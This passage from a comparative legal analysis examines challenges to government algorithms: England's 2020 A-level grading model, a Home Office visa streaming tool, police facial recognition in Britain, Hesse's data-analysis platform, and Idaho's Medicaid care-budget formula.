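Here r is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records in the earlier groups or the 2020 group, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's earlier pupils had achieved a B or better. The forecast was 43.7% for the 2020 group and 38.3% for the earlier pupils, a difference of 5.4 points, and r was 0.89. The predicted share was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%, which gave 17 of the 35 pupils a B or better.

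The teachers' predicted grades do not appear in this formula. In larger classes, only their ranking affected a pupil's result.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It measured size with a harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the mean was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model did not use those grades, and between 5 and 15 it combined them with past results. A school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years had a mean of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% of its prediction.

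### Why the best pupil at a weak school could hardly get an A*

Suppose 30 pupils at a school take chemistry in 2020. Over the previous three years, nobody got an A* and 10% got an A. This year's group has the same GCSE results as earlier groups, except that Maya, whose results are in the top tenth nationally, replaces one average pupil. Her teachers rank her first and predict an A*.

In the national data that Ofqual used for its example, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth achieved an A*, compared with 0.5% of those near the middle. In a class of 30, replacing one pupil near the middle with one from the top tenth raises the forecast share of A* grades by about 1.2 percentage points.

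| | Past share | Adjustment for the new group | Predicted share | Pupils out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.2 points | 1.2% | 0 |
| A or better | 10% | +2.4 points | 12.4% | 4 |

A share of 1.2% is about a third of one pupil, and the model needed at least half a pupil to award an A*, so Maya gets an A. Her GCSE record helps the pupil ranked fourth, who also gets an A because the school has four As instead of the three it would have had without her. Maya could still get an A* if the final step lowered the national boundary far enough. In a class of three, she would have automatically received the A* her teachers gave her.

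The same arithmetic applied to the lowest grades. In Ofqual's example, 4 of the school's 89 earlier pupils had failed, and the model gave a failing grade to the lowest-ranked of the 35 pupils in 2020.

Ofqual knew that bright pupils at historically weak schools, like Maya, could get the wrong grades. In a written statement to the committee, Ofqual (2020) estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades. It could not tell in advance which grades to change, and it relied on appeals to correct them.

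### Whose grades the model lowered

The model set 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades below the teachers' predictions and about 2% above them. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all entries fell by two or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of results were within one grade of the prediction, but a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade, as Taylor acknowledged to MPs.

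Ofqual's technical report compares types of school by their share of top grades, not by how many predictions the model lowered:

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020, as calculated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
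| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most, largely because they had more small classes, where the teachers' generous grades stood. Some subjects benefited for the same reason. In Latin, 72% of schools had entries small enough to be fully exempt from the model, compared with 9% in mathematics. The share of pupils with an A* in Latin was 19 percentage points above the statistical forecast, while in mathematics the difference was 0.2 points.

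Taylor told MPs that the model had reduced private schools' advantage. This is compatible with the table because he was comparing the results with teachers' unadjusted grades, under which private schools would have gained even more.

The effect on poorer pupils also depends on how one measures it. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into three groups by the deprivation of their home area. Compared with the teachers' grades, the model lowered the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest group and 8.3 for the best-off group. At A or above, it lowered the share by 10.4 points for the poorest group and 11.4 for the best-off group. But teachers had given the poorest group fewer of these top grades, so that group lost a third of them, while the best-off group lost 29%.

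Ofqual warned against reading too much into these figures, partly because research suggests that teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades more than those of other pupils. It preferred to compare the calculated grades with those from earlier years. The gap between the groups had hardly changed, and Ofqual concluded that the process was not biased. But a model that exactly reproduced existing inequalities would also leave the gap unchanged.

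### The claims that lawyers prepared

In England, people who want judicial review normally first send the public body a pre-action letter, which sets out their case and gives the body a chance to change its decision. Several groups did this in August 2020. A pre-action letter does not begin a court case, although some announcements described legal action as "launched".

Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a west London comprehensive, worked with Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and law. A Foxglove press release in Statewatch's *Legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers’ exams* (2020) announced a first letter on 12 August, the day before the results. The formal pre-action letter followed on 14 August. According to Foxglove, it argued that the model exceeded Ofqual's statutory powers and broke key principles of data protection law. Both arguments rested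 on the complaint that Ofqual was grading schools instead of pupils. *A-Level Students Launch Legal Challenge Against Ofqual* (Mallinder, 2020) quotes the letter's further claim that the system was "irrational, arbitrary" and ignored relevant considerations.

Parfitt-Ford was happy with his own grades and was acting for other students, so Ofqual might have questioned whether he had enough of an interest to sue. The Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings public-interest cases, supported six students with a more obvious stake. Landmark Chambers' *A level results system systemic judicial review brought by Good Law Project* says that the model had put each of them at least two grades below their teachers' prediction. Their main, narrower argument was that students could not appeal on the ground that a grade did not reflect their ability. The group's founder, Jo Maugham, gave Ofqual and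 Williamson until Wednesday 19 August to act before filing a High Court claim, according to LBC's *Legal expert gives Gavin Williamson deadline to "sort out" A-level debacle* (2020).

Ofqual never had to defend itself in court, but its technical report and evidence to MPs show how it would probably have responded. Taylor said that the law required grades to be valid, consistent in standard from year to year and trusted by the public. Ofqual could refuse a minister's direction only if the direction directly contradicted these duties. The model did well at keeping standards consistent. Ofqual cited tests on 2019 data as evidence of validity. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants. However, the tests assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could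 check.

The Good Law Project objected that students could not themselves appeal on the ground that the model had produced the wrong grade. Ofqual replied that students could complain directly about bias or discrimination, and that schools could appeal for them if the model had produced the wrong grade, for example because an exceptional pupil did not fit the school's past results.

A court might well have hesitated to choose between statistical models, especially when Ofqual's duties conflicted. The argument about appeals was easier to decide, but winning it would probably have only improved the appeals process and left the model in place. The withdrawal gave students more than that claim was likely to win them.

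### From results to withdrawal in four days

Scotland's government had already abandoned a similar model, restoring teachers' grades on 11 August after a week of protests. Williamson responded that day by planning a new kind of appeal for English students, based on mock exams, which schools set as practice for the real ones. Ofqual warned that it might not be able to deliver this within its legal duties.

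The results came out on Thursday 13 August. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual published rules for the mock appeals at about three o'clock that Saturday afternoon, believing it had agreed them with Williamson's office. The rules kept these appeals in line with teachers' predictions. Head teachers had already signed a declaration of the grade each pupil was most likely to have achieved, and Ofqual thought it irresponsible to let them sign a higher one based on an incomplete mock.

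Williamson phoned that evening to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at around 10pm, and Ofqual removed the rules from its website. By then it expected appeals based on mock exam results to give 85% to 90% of candidates what were in effect their teachers' grades, while a minority would miss out because they could not use this route. On Sunday evening the board decided that the only orderly solution was to give everyone their teachers' grades. Williamson announced the change at 4pm on Monday 17 August.

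The lawyers thought they had contributed to the withdrawal. Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020) says the announcement came "in the wake of an imminent judicial review". On the same Monday, the Greater Manchester Combined Authority, a regional public body, sent Ofqual another pre-action letter. FE Week's *Legal action threat over A-level results fiasco* reports that the equality regulator had also warned that it might intervene.

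Taylor attributed the withdrawal to lost public confidence, and his account of the weekend does not mention the threatened claims. That isn't conclusive, since a regulator has little reason to credit people who were about to sue it. Better evidence of the cause is that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all withdrew similar models, although the English letters were not directed at their regulators. All four nations saw public anger, and more than 250,000 people had signed Parfitt-Ford's petition. Scotland's reversal also made it harder for English ministers to argue that they had no alternative.

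Pressure from MPs is harder to measure. The committee had asked in July for the model to be published, but Ofqual held back the algebra and the definition of a small class until results day. At the September hearing, MPs from the governing party criticised the results as strongly as the opposition did. One of them, Christian Wakeford, described a college where the model had lowered more than 70% of students' grades. The criticism shows how little support the grades had in parliament, but not what MPs told ministers privately that weekend.

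Ofqual's Julie Swan told the committee that in its first advice to ministers, on 16 March, Ofqual had said that fair moderation of teachers' estimates would be "challenging, if not impossible". On 7 August it briefed the prime minister's office on the risk to unusually strong pupils. The government went ahead anyway and changed course only after students had received their grades.

The legal letters may have brought the decision forward, but it would probably have come without them. Ofqual's own legal duties had more influence. The regulator believed they ruled out Williamson's version of the mock appeals, so ministers lost their last means of keeping the model. This conclusion rests mainly on Taylor's account, which also shows Ofqual standing up for its independence.

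### What the withdrawal repaired

Ofqual told the exam boards to give each A-level candidate the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. The withdrawal reversed every reduction, and the few pupils whose grades the model had raised kept the higher grades. Few claimants in the other cases got such a complete correction so quickly, and these students did not have to apply for it.

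A better grade did not always restore a university place. Universities had spent four days filling their courses, and some students who now met the conditions of their offers had to wait until 2021. The change also did not help many private candidates, who study outside a school and often had no teacher able to assess them. About 3,300 private candidates received an A-level grade that summer, fewer than in a normal year.

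Past results still influenced some grades. Ofqual learned from interviews with staff that some schools had told teachers to start from the grades of earlier years, or had adjusted the predictions centrally to match them. A strong pupil at such a school could still have a grade that reflected earlier pupils' performance. Students generally could not appeal against a teacher's judgment unless they alleged bias or a failure to do the job properly. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he was now receiving more complaints about the reversal than about the original grades.

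Results rose sharply. Teachers' predictions alone put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. The government cancelled exams again in 2021 and used teachers' grades without a statistical model, and results rose further. Ofqual then brought them down in two steps, returning to roughly the 2019 standard in 2023, three years after the government dropped the algorithm.

Because the grades were withdrawn, no judge decided whether Ofqual could lawfully grade pupils from their school's past results, or what data protection law required of it. In Australia, the government likewise gave way in Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt case before a court could set a precedent.

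### The Home Office's visa-sorting tool

Earlier the same month, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, stopped using another algorithm before a hearing. Its "streaming tool" sorted visa applications into green, yellow and red groups, partly by nationality. Green applications went through quickly, and red ones received the closest scrutiny.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with Foxglove's support. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) summarises the grounds. The charity argued that using nationality in this way was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. It also called the tool irrational because it created a feedback loop in which officials were more likely to refuse applicants from a suspect country, and the Home Office then used the high refusal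 rate to keep that country on the suspect list. The colour was meant to allocate work, but it could also influence the official who made the final decision.

The dispute over the Home Office's visa streaming tool had gone much further than the one over exam grades. Legal action began in October 2017, according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*, and the claimants filed for judicial review in June 2020, according to Trendall's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). They asked the court to declare the tool unlawful and forbid its use until the Home Office had reviewed it. On 3 August, government lawyers wrote to tell the claimants that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and it stopped on 7 August.

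In the visa case, the lawsuit is the most likely reason the Home Office stopped using the tool. It had used the tool for years and stopped after the claimants filed their case but before a judge could hear it. Its promise closely matched the temporary halt they had requested, though they did not get the declaration. Visa applicants abroad also had far less political influence than hundreds of thousands of British families waiting for exam results.

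Under the letter quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office would stop using the tool only "pending a redesign of the process", although many reports said it had "scrapped" the tool. The Home Office promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. According to Computer Weekly (2020), it aimed to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020 and planned to assess the new process for its effects on equality and data protection.

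The Home Office had therefore announced a successor system from the start. The August 2020 announcements show that the old tool stopped, but not what replaced it or whether nationality still affected how closely officials examined an application. A consent order could have set enforceable limits on the replacement, whereas a letter promising a redesign gave the charity much less to rely on. Anyone who objected to the new process would probably have had to bring another case.

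## Police systems that returned after the law was repaired: South Wales and Hesse

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), three Court of Appeal judges held that the force had broken the law by scanning the faces of passers-by and comparing them with photographs of wanted people. In 2023, Germany's constitutional court ruled against laws that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg search many databases at once with analysis software. Both courts found gaps in the rules, as the court in The Hague had with SyRI, but did not object to the technology itself. The Dutch parliament never revived SyRI's legal basis, but British police and the state of Hesse repaired their rules and carried on using the technology.

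### How live facial recognition works

Before using the cameras, the police draw up a watchlist of photographs of people they are looking for, mostly pictures taken in custody. Software converts each face into numbers that describe its features. Cameras on a van or pole then film everyone who walks past, and the software converts their faces in the same way and compares them with the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold, which the police can adjust.

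An officer then compares the two pictures. If they seem to show the same person, nearby colleagues may stop, question or arrest the passer-by. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people who are on the list. South Wales Police deleted the facial measurements immediately but kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

South Wales Police used its facial recognition system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had captured his face twice in Cardiff, on Queen Street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. On Queen Street, the police were looking for 919 people. The system found ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. With support from the rights organisation Liberty, Bridges sought judicial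 review, lost in 2019 and appealed.

### What the force had failed to do

The Court of Appeal thought the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One category on the list was "persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone of interest to the police. The documents described the kinds of event where the force had tried the system, but did not require, for example, reasonable grounds for thinking that someone on the watchlist would be at the chosen location. The interference with private life therefore breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires it to be "in accordance with the law". The judges left open whether the missing rules should be national or local, but the police had to publish them.

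The force's data protection impact assessment, which the law requires before high-risk processing of personal data, was also deficient. It assumed that Article 8 was satisfied, so it did not properly address the risks to people's rights.

The third failure concerned bias and the equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes. A police officer had examined 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and seen no sign of bias. About 98% of the people in the correct alerts were "white north European", as were about 98% of those in the false alerts. But the system had deleted the data of people who walked past without causing an alert, so the officer did not know their race or sex, and nobody could compare error rates between groups.

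The Japanese company NEC supplied the software and would not release details of the faces used to train it. The judges accepted that NEC might have commercial reasons for this, but the police could not meet their own duty by relying on the supplier's assurances. The officer's check of each alert was not enough either, since people also make mistakes when they identify strangers. The court found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, without finding that it was.

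Bridges lost on proportionality. He had complained about two particular occasions, and the effect on him was slight because the system had processed his face almost instantly and no officer had spoken to him. The judges noted that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to weigh its effects on everyone.

The court granted only a declaration that the force's use of the technology, on the two dates and since, had breached Article 8, data protection law and the equality duty. It did not forbid further use or award compensation. Both sides agreed that no other remedy was needed but disagreed about the declaration's wording, and the judges chose the version the police had proposed. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a note by barristers, calls the result a narrow victory. The force could correct all three faults by publishing clearer rules, rewriting its assessment and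 testing the software.

### The repairs and the 2023 test

South Wales Police did not appeal. The judges had suggested that the Home Secretary could amend the national code on surveillance cameras to make local policies more consistent, and a revised code took effect in January 2022. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers in England and Wales, issued guidance on live facial recognition two months later.

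The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, answered the complaint about bias. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports its tests of a newer version of the NEC software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for acting extras, and sent them through the crowd at five real police operations in the summer of 2022. It later replayed video from the operations against a watchlist that included the volunteers' photographs, to see how often the software recognised them. To measure false matches, it replayed the video against about 178,000 police photographs of other people, a list large enough to produce errors often enough to compare between groups.

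All results in the table use the same face-detection settings. White volunteers made 45% of the walks past the cameras, Black volunteers 29% and Asian volunteers 26%.

| Threshold | Correctly recognised | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
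| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain it. Mansfield found no significant difference at 0.60, the software's default setting, and recommended that the police use that threshold or a higher one.

Police watchlists are much shorter than the one in the test. After adjusting for this and making face detection less strict, Mansfield estimated that the software would recognise 89% of people on a list at the 0.60 threshold. It would falsely match about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 photographs, and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. On a London shopping street with 35,000 passers-by in a day, the longer list would produce about six false alerts. An earlier version of the software had falsely matched about one person in 1,000,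 even with shorter lists.

The difference between groups at 0.60 was not statistically significant, but the table lists only six volunteers with false matches at that setting, too few to rule out a real difference, and none of them was white. For a list of 10,000, Mansfield estimated false match rates of about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and less than one in 10,000 for white men. The software also recognised only 83% of the Black women who were on the list, and the gap between them and everyone else fell just short of statistical significance.

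The study did much of what the court had asked, because the equality duty requires a public body to investigate, not to reach a particular result. The investigation mattered because it showed that the software produced more false matches for Black people at low thresholds, and the police could choose the threshold.

The police resumed using live facial recognition before they had these results. South Wales Police ran one of the test's five operations on 13 August 2022, on the Cardiff street where Bridges said the cameras had filmed him. The Metropolitan Police said the study gave it the confidence to resume after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

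### From vans to fixed cameras

By 2026, police were using live facial recognition on a much larger scale. In a six-month pilot in the London borough of Croydon, the Metropolitan Police temporarily mounted cameras on structures such as lampposts and monitored them remotely. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, nearly as many as South Wales Police may have scanned in all the operations considered in the Bridges case. The pilot led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people who passed. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

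The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5% from the previous year, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). This does not show that the cameras reduced crime without figures for similar areas that had no cameras. The government has separately spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales.

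Other police forces and other kinds of search use different software, so the 2023 results cannot be assumed to apply to them. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes two studies of its own system. Both found that the system was more likely to identify Black men on a watchlist than members of any other group on it, and one found the difference statistically significant.

A system for searching stored images had a more serious fault. According to DIGIT, its false match rate in some circumstances was 5.5% for Black people and 4.0% for Asian people, but only 0.04% for white people. The government asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to the official summary of *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The Home Office has since tested a replacement, which forces can start using in 2027. In 2020, the Court of Appeal said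 it hoped every force using facial recognition would do everything reasonable to check for bias, but this was not part of the declaration, which bound only South Wales Police.

### The 2026 challenge in London

In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because the software had matched him with a photograph of his brother. They questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the policy the Metropolitan Police adopted that September.

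They argued, as Bridges had, that it left officers too much discretion. The press summary of the High Court of Justice's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) explains why they lost. The policy allowed the cameras only in three situations:

- at crime hotspots, or places associated with missing persons
- to protect major events and important infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggested that a person the police were looking for was likely to be present.

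The policy also set detailed criteria for watchlists and required senior officers to authorise each use and assess whether it was proportionate. The claimants said the hotspot rule let the police cover large parts of London. The judges said the police identified hotspots from crime data, intelligence and the organisation's experience, not from an individual officer's hunch. They concluded that the policy did not have the defects found in Bridges.

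Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that Thompson and Carlo framed their case so narrowly that significant questions remain unanswered. They challenged a general policy but did not argue that it was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. The court also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because these did not help to answer the legal question. Bridges had complained about two occasions, so neither judgment decided whether routinely scanning hundreds of thousands of people is proportionate.

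By 30 April 2026, Big Brother Watch was raising money for an appeal (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026). Liberty asked the Metropolitan Police to pause its use of facial recognition until parliament passed a specific law. Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, told Foot (*Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026) that safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached city centres.

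### The planned British law

After a public consultation, the government announced in November 2026 that it would introduce such a law. The Home Office acknowledged that the existing rules were scattered across "a vast patchwork system". Under its proposals, the police could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people could be in the area, and would have to use independently tested technology. Six years earlier, the Court of Appeal had noted that the South Wales policy lacked a similar condition on location.

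A new independent watchdog would oversee the police and could, in extreme cases, seek an injunction to stop a force using facial recognition. That would be a much stronger remedy than the declaration Bridges obtained, and a court could intervene without a passer-by having to bring a case. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) identifies the planned legislation as the Police Reform Bill and reports that the surveillance camera commissioner supports it but wants the safeguards defined. The bill is not yet law, and the police still rely largely on their own policies.

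### Hesse's police platform

Police in Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt, use hessenDATA, a platform that runs on software from the American data-analysis company Palantir. Hesse passed a law authorising automated data analysis by police in 2018, and Hamburg later passed a similar one. JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023) explains that the laws let police link separate databases on one platform and search across them. An officer could look up a car, for example, and see the people, addresses and phone numbers connected with it in files that different units had created for different purposes.

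The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights litigation group, organised constitutional complaints against both laws. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the main complaint about data analysis. According to the headnotes of its decision, *Automated data analysis* (2023), analysing people's data in this way interferes with their right to control how their personal information is used. This applies even though the police already hold the data, because combining them can reveal things that no single file contains.

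How serious the interference is depends partly on how the police first obtained the data. Information from a bugged home needs more protection than an ordinary crime report. The kinds and amount of data and the method of analysis also matter. Searching for a name is less intrusive than using a program that looks for patterns on its own and rates people as dangerous. The more intrusive the analysis, the stronger the reason the police need. For the most intrusive kinds, there must be at least an identifiable danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life.

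The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set no adequate threshold for when the police could analyse data. They allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes in general, without requiring signs of a specific danger, and barely limited the data or methods the police could use. A legislature could respond by raising the threshold, restricting the data and methods, or combining the two.

### Why one law stayed in force and the other did not

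The court found both provisions unconstitutional (press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). It declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse's stay in force until the state replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

The police in Hamburg were not using their power, so losing it had no practical effect. In Hesse, however, the police used the platform thousands of times a year, and a sudden stop could have disrupted their work.

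The German judges also wrote temporary rules for Hesse. The police could use this power only if they suspected that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger life, limb, or the security of the state or the country. They had to give written reasons in each case and could not use information from highly intrusive sources such as phone taps, bugged homes or undercover officers. These restrictions took effect at once, whereas Bridges won a declaration that left the police to draft the new rules.

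The court ruled on the two states' legislation, not on the software, so a state could use the same product under a better law. Some news reports blurred this distinction. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) suggested by its title that the court had ruled on the software, and called the decision a win for Palantir's critics.

Hesse amended its law in the summer of 2023, before the court's deadline, and kept the platform. The new version sets different conditions for different degrees of danger. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte brought another constitutional complaint against it, which was still pending in mid-2025.

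### Did the rulings restrain the police or help them expand?

On the more favourable view, the remedies worked. Londoners can now read the criteria for watchlists and camera locations, and the police have measured how error rates vary between groups. Hesse operated under strict temporary limits and then had to pass a new law. The courts had asked for rules rather than an end to the practice, so continuing under better rules did not evade the judgments.

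Critics can point out that the rulings also showed governments how to make wider use lawful. In 2026, the High Court upheld the London policy because it had avoided the faults found in Bridges. According to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said on the day of the German constitutional court's ruling that it allowed automated analysis in principle. He promised to use the ruling as the basis for a law on Bavaria's own new system, which the state parliament passed in 2024. The British government states a similar aim in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which says its planned law will support the adoption of new surveillance technology as well as provide safeguards.

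The rulings removed some of the legal uncertainty that might have slowed the expansion, but that does not mean they caused it. The Home Office was funding the South Wales trials before Bridges won, and Bavaria had chosen Palantir's software in 2022. Better accuracy and political support would probably have encouraged wider use anyway.

The second view fits Britain better than Germany. The Court of Appeal required clear rules and a proper investigation of bias, and a police force could meet both requirements while scanning many more people. The German court also limited what a new law could allow. No state can let its police carry out the most intrusive analyses without an identifiable danger.

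## Home-care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas: orders to stop and to redesign

Medicaid, the American public health program for people on low incomes, pays carers who help disabled people live at home. In the 2010s, Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to decide how much of this care each person could have, and courts in both states stopped some of the resulting cuts. An Arkansas judge barred the formula until the state adopted it by the proper procedure, and the ban ended within a year. In Idaho, a federal judge went further than the courts in the British and German police cases by supervising the redesign. The state agreed in 2016 to build a new budget tool but was still looking for one in January 2026.

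### How Idaho calculated a care budget

The Idaho program serves adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. It had about 3,600 participants in 2012. It covers services such as skilled nursing, supported employment, home-delivered meals and help with chores. Each year the state's Department of Health and Welfare sets a budget for each participant, who must plan services within it.

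The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the department arrived at the figure. An assessor working for a contractor visited the participant, usually spoke to a guardian or relative as well, and filled in a form of about six pages. For toileting, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". Software then turned the answers into money. It started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and adjusted it for each characteristic:

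budget = constant + or − an amount for each characteristic

For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75 in 2011. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for age and added $8,881.87 for type of living situation, giving $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

The department had calculated these amounts using regression, a statistical method that finds the amounts that best predict past participants' care costs from their characteristics. Such a formula can be right on average but badly wrong for a person with unusual needs.

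In July 2011, the department changed the formula. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the department added living situation, dropped the need for help with mobility, and reduced the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. Numerous budgets fell that autumn, although the lower constant alone does not show this, because the other amounts in the formula changed too. Courthouse News reports that the lawsuits challenged individual cuts of more than 50%.

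The department's letters gave participants their new budget without explaining why it was lower. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group whose lawyers represented the participants, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the department called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula.

### The injunction against the cuts

Twelve participants sued in January 2012. The court temporarily restored their services within weeks, and in March both sides agreed to a preliminary injunction, an interim order that required the department to return the plaintiffs to the service plans they had before July 2011. The department could not cut their services to fit the new budgets until it sent them a court-approved notice and offered them a fair hearing.

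At first the order protected only the people who had sued. The ACLU of Idaho accused the department of continuing to send the faulty notices to everyone else. In March 2014, Judge B. Lynn Winmill allowed the case to proceed as a class action and extended the injunction to all participants. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014) put the restored assistance at about $16 million.

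According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014), the department had objected that the lead plaintiffs were unsuitable representatives because they would keep their older budgets for as long as the case lasted, and so now had a reason to prolong it.

The US constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. On appeal, the department argued that participants had no right to the money because it set budgets afresh every year, so nobody could expect last year's amount to continue. It also argued that a new budget was only a calculation until officials turned down a service plan.

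The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in 2015. Idaho's regulations entitled participants to services up to the value of their budgets, and the Constitution protects such an entitlement as property. A lower budget took away the right to plan the same level of care. The state could not define that right by its procedure for reducing it. The notices were inadequate because people cannot prepare a defence against a cut without knowing the reason for it.

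The injunction did not compensate anyone for services lost before it took effect. Under the Eleventh Amendment, federal courts generally cannot make an unwilling state pay for past harm, but they can order it to obey the law in the future. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction partly because it restored only future budgets.

### What the judge found in 2016

In March 2016, Winmill examined how the department had built the formula. It had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and others contained incomplete or unbelievable figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. Winmill put the unused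 share at 66%, apparently leaving out the 1,300 discarded at the start.

The department's analyst replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically valid result. Winmill thought that even if this was true, so many known errors were a sign of unknown ones and of a lack of quality control. The area around the city of Caldwell was substantially under-represented in the data, which the analyst blamed on a change in record-keeping there.

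The department also showed that the average participant used less than the authorised budget, but this did not help people whose own budgets were too small. Its staff estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to as many as 10% or 15% of participants, or hundreds of people.

Such a high error rate made testing and appeals important. The department knew that it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. A program manager testified that the department had always planned regular tests but had received legal advice to halt them during the litigation. If so, the lawsuit delayed checks that the claimants wanted.

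Officials had once reviewed budgets on request and raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, but the department had abolished the procedure. The error rate across all budgets may have been lower, since people with strong complaints were probably more likely to ask for a review.

The remaining appeals process was much harder to use. Managers could raise a budget only if the person needed more for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined, and they did not have to give reasons for refusing. Preparing an appeal took hours of collecting documents and finding witnesses, and 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. The program manager said "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal.

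Participants also needed to see how the assessor had scored them, because assessors copied scores by hand from one page to another and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Part of the score came from a commercial questionnaire, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised (SIB-R). Participants could look at its questions and answers but could not copy them, and hearing officers would not make the department provide the SIB-R booklet for an appeal.

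The publisher argued that copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers. Winmill weighed this harm against the importance of the scores and the risk of mistakes, and found the ban unconstitutional. The department could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages, under an order restricting their use. The Lazio court took a similar view of copyright a year later in the Italian teacher transfer case.

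### What the 2016 ruling required

The ACLU's account says that the court "struck down" the formula. The operative part is narrower. It gave the department 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see the parts of the SIB-R they needed and use them in an appeal
- to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a budget cut
- to define "health and safety" and explain what evidence people had to provide
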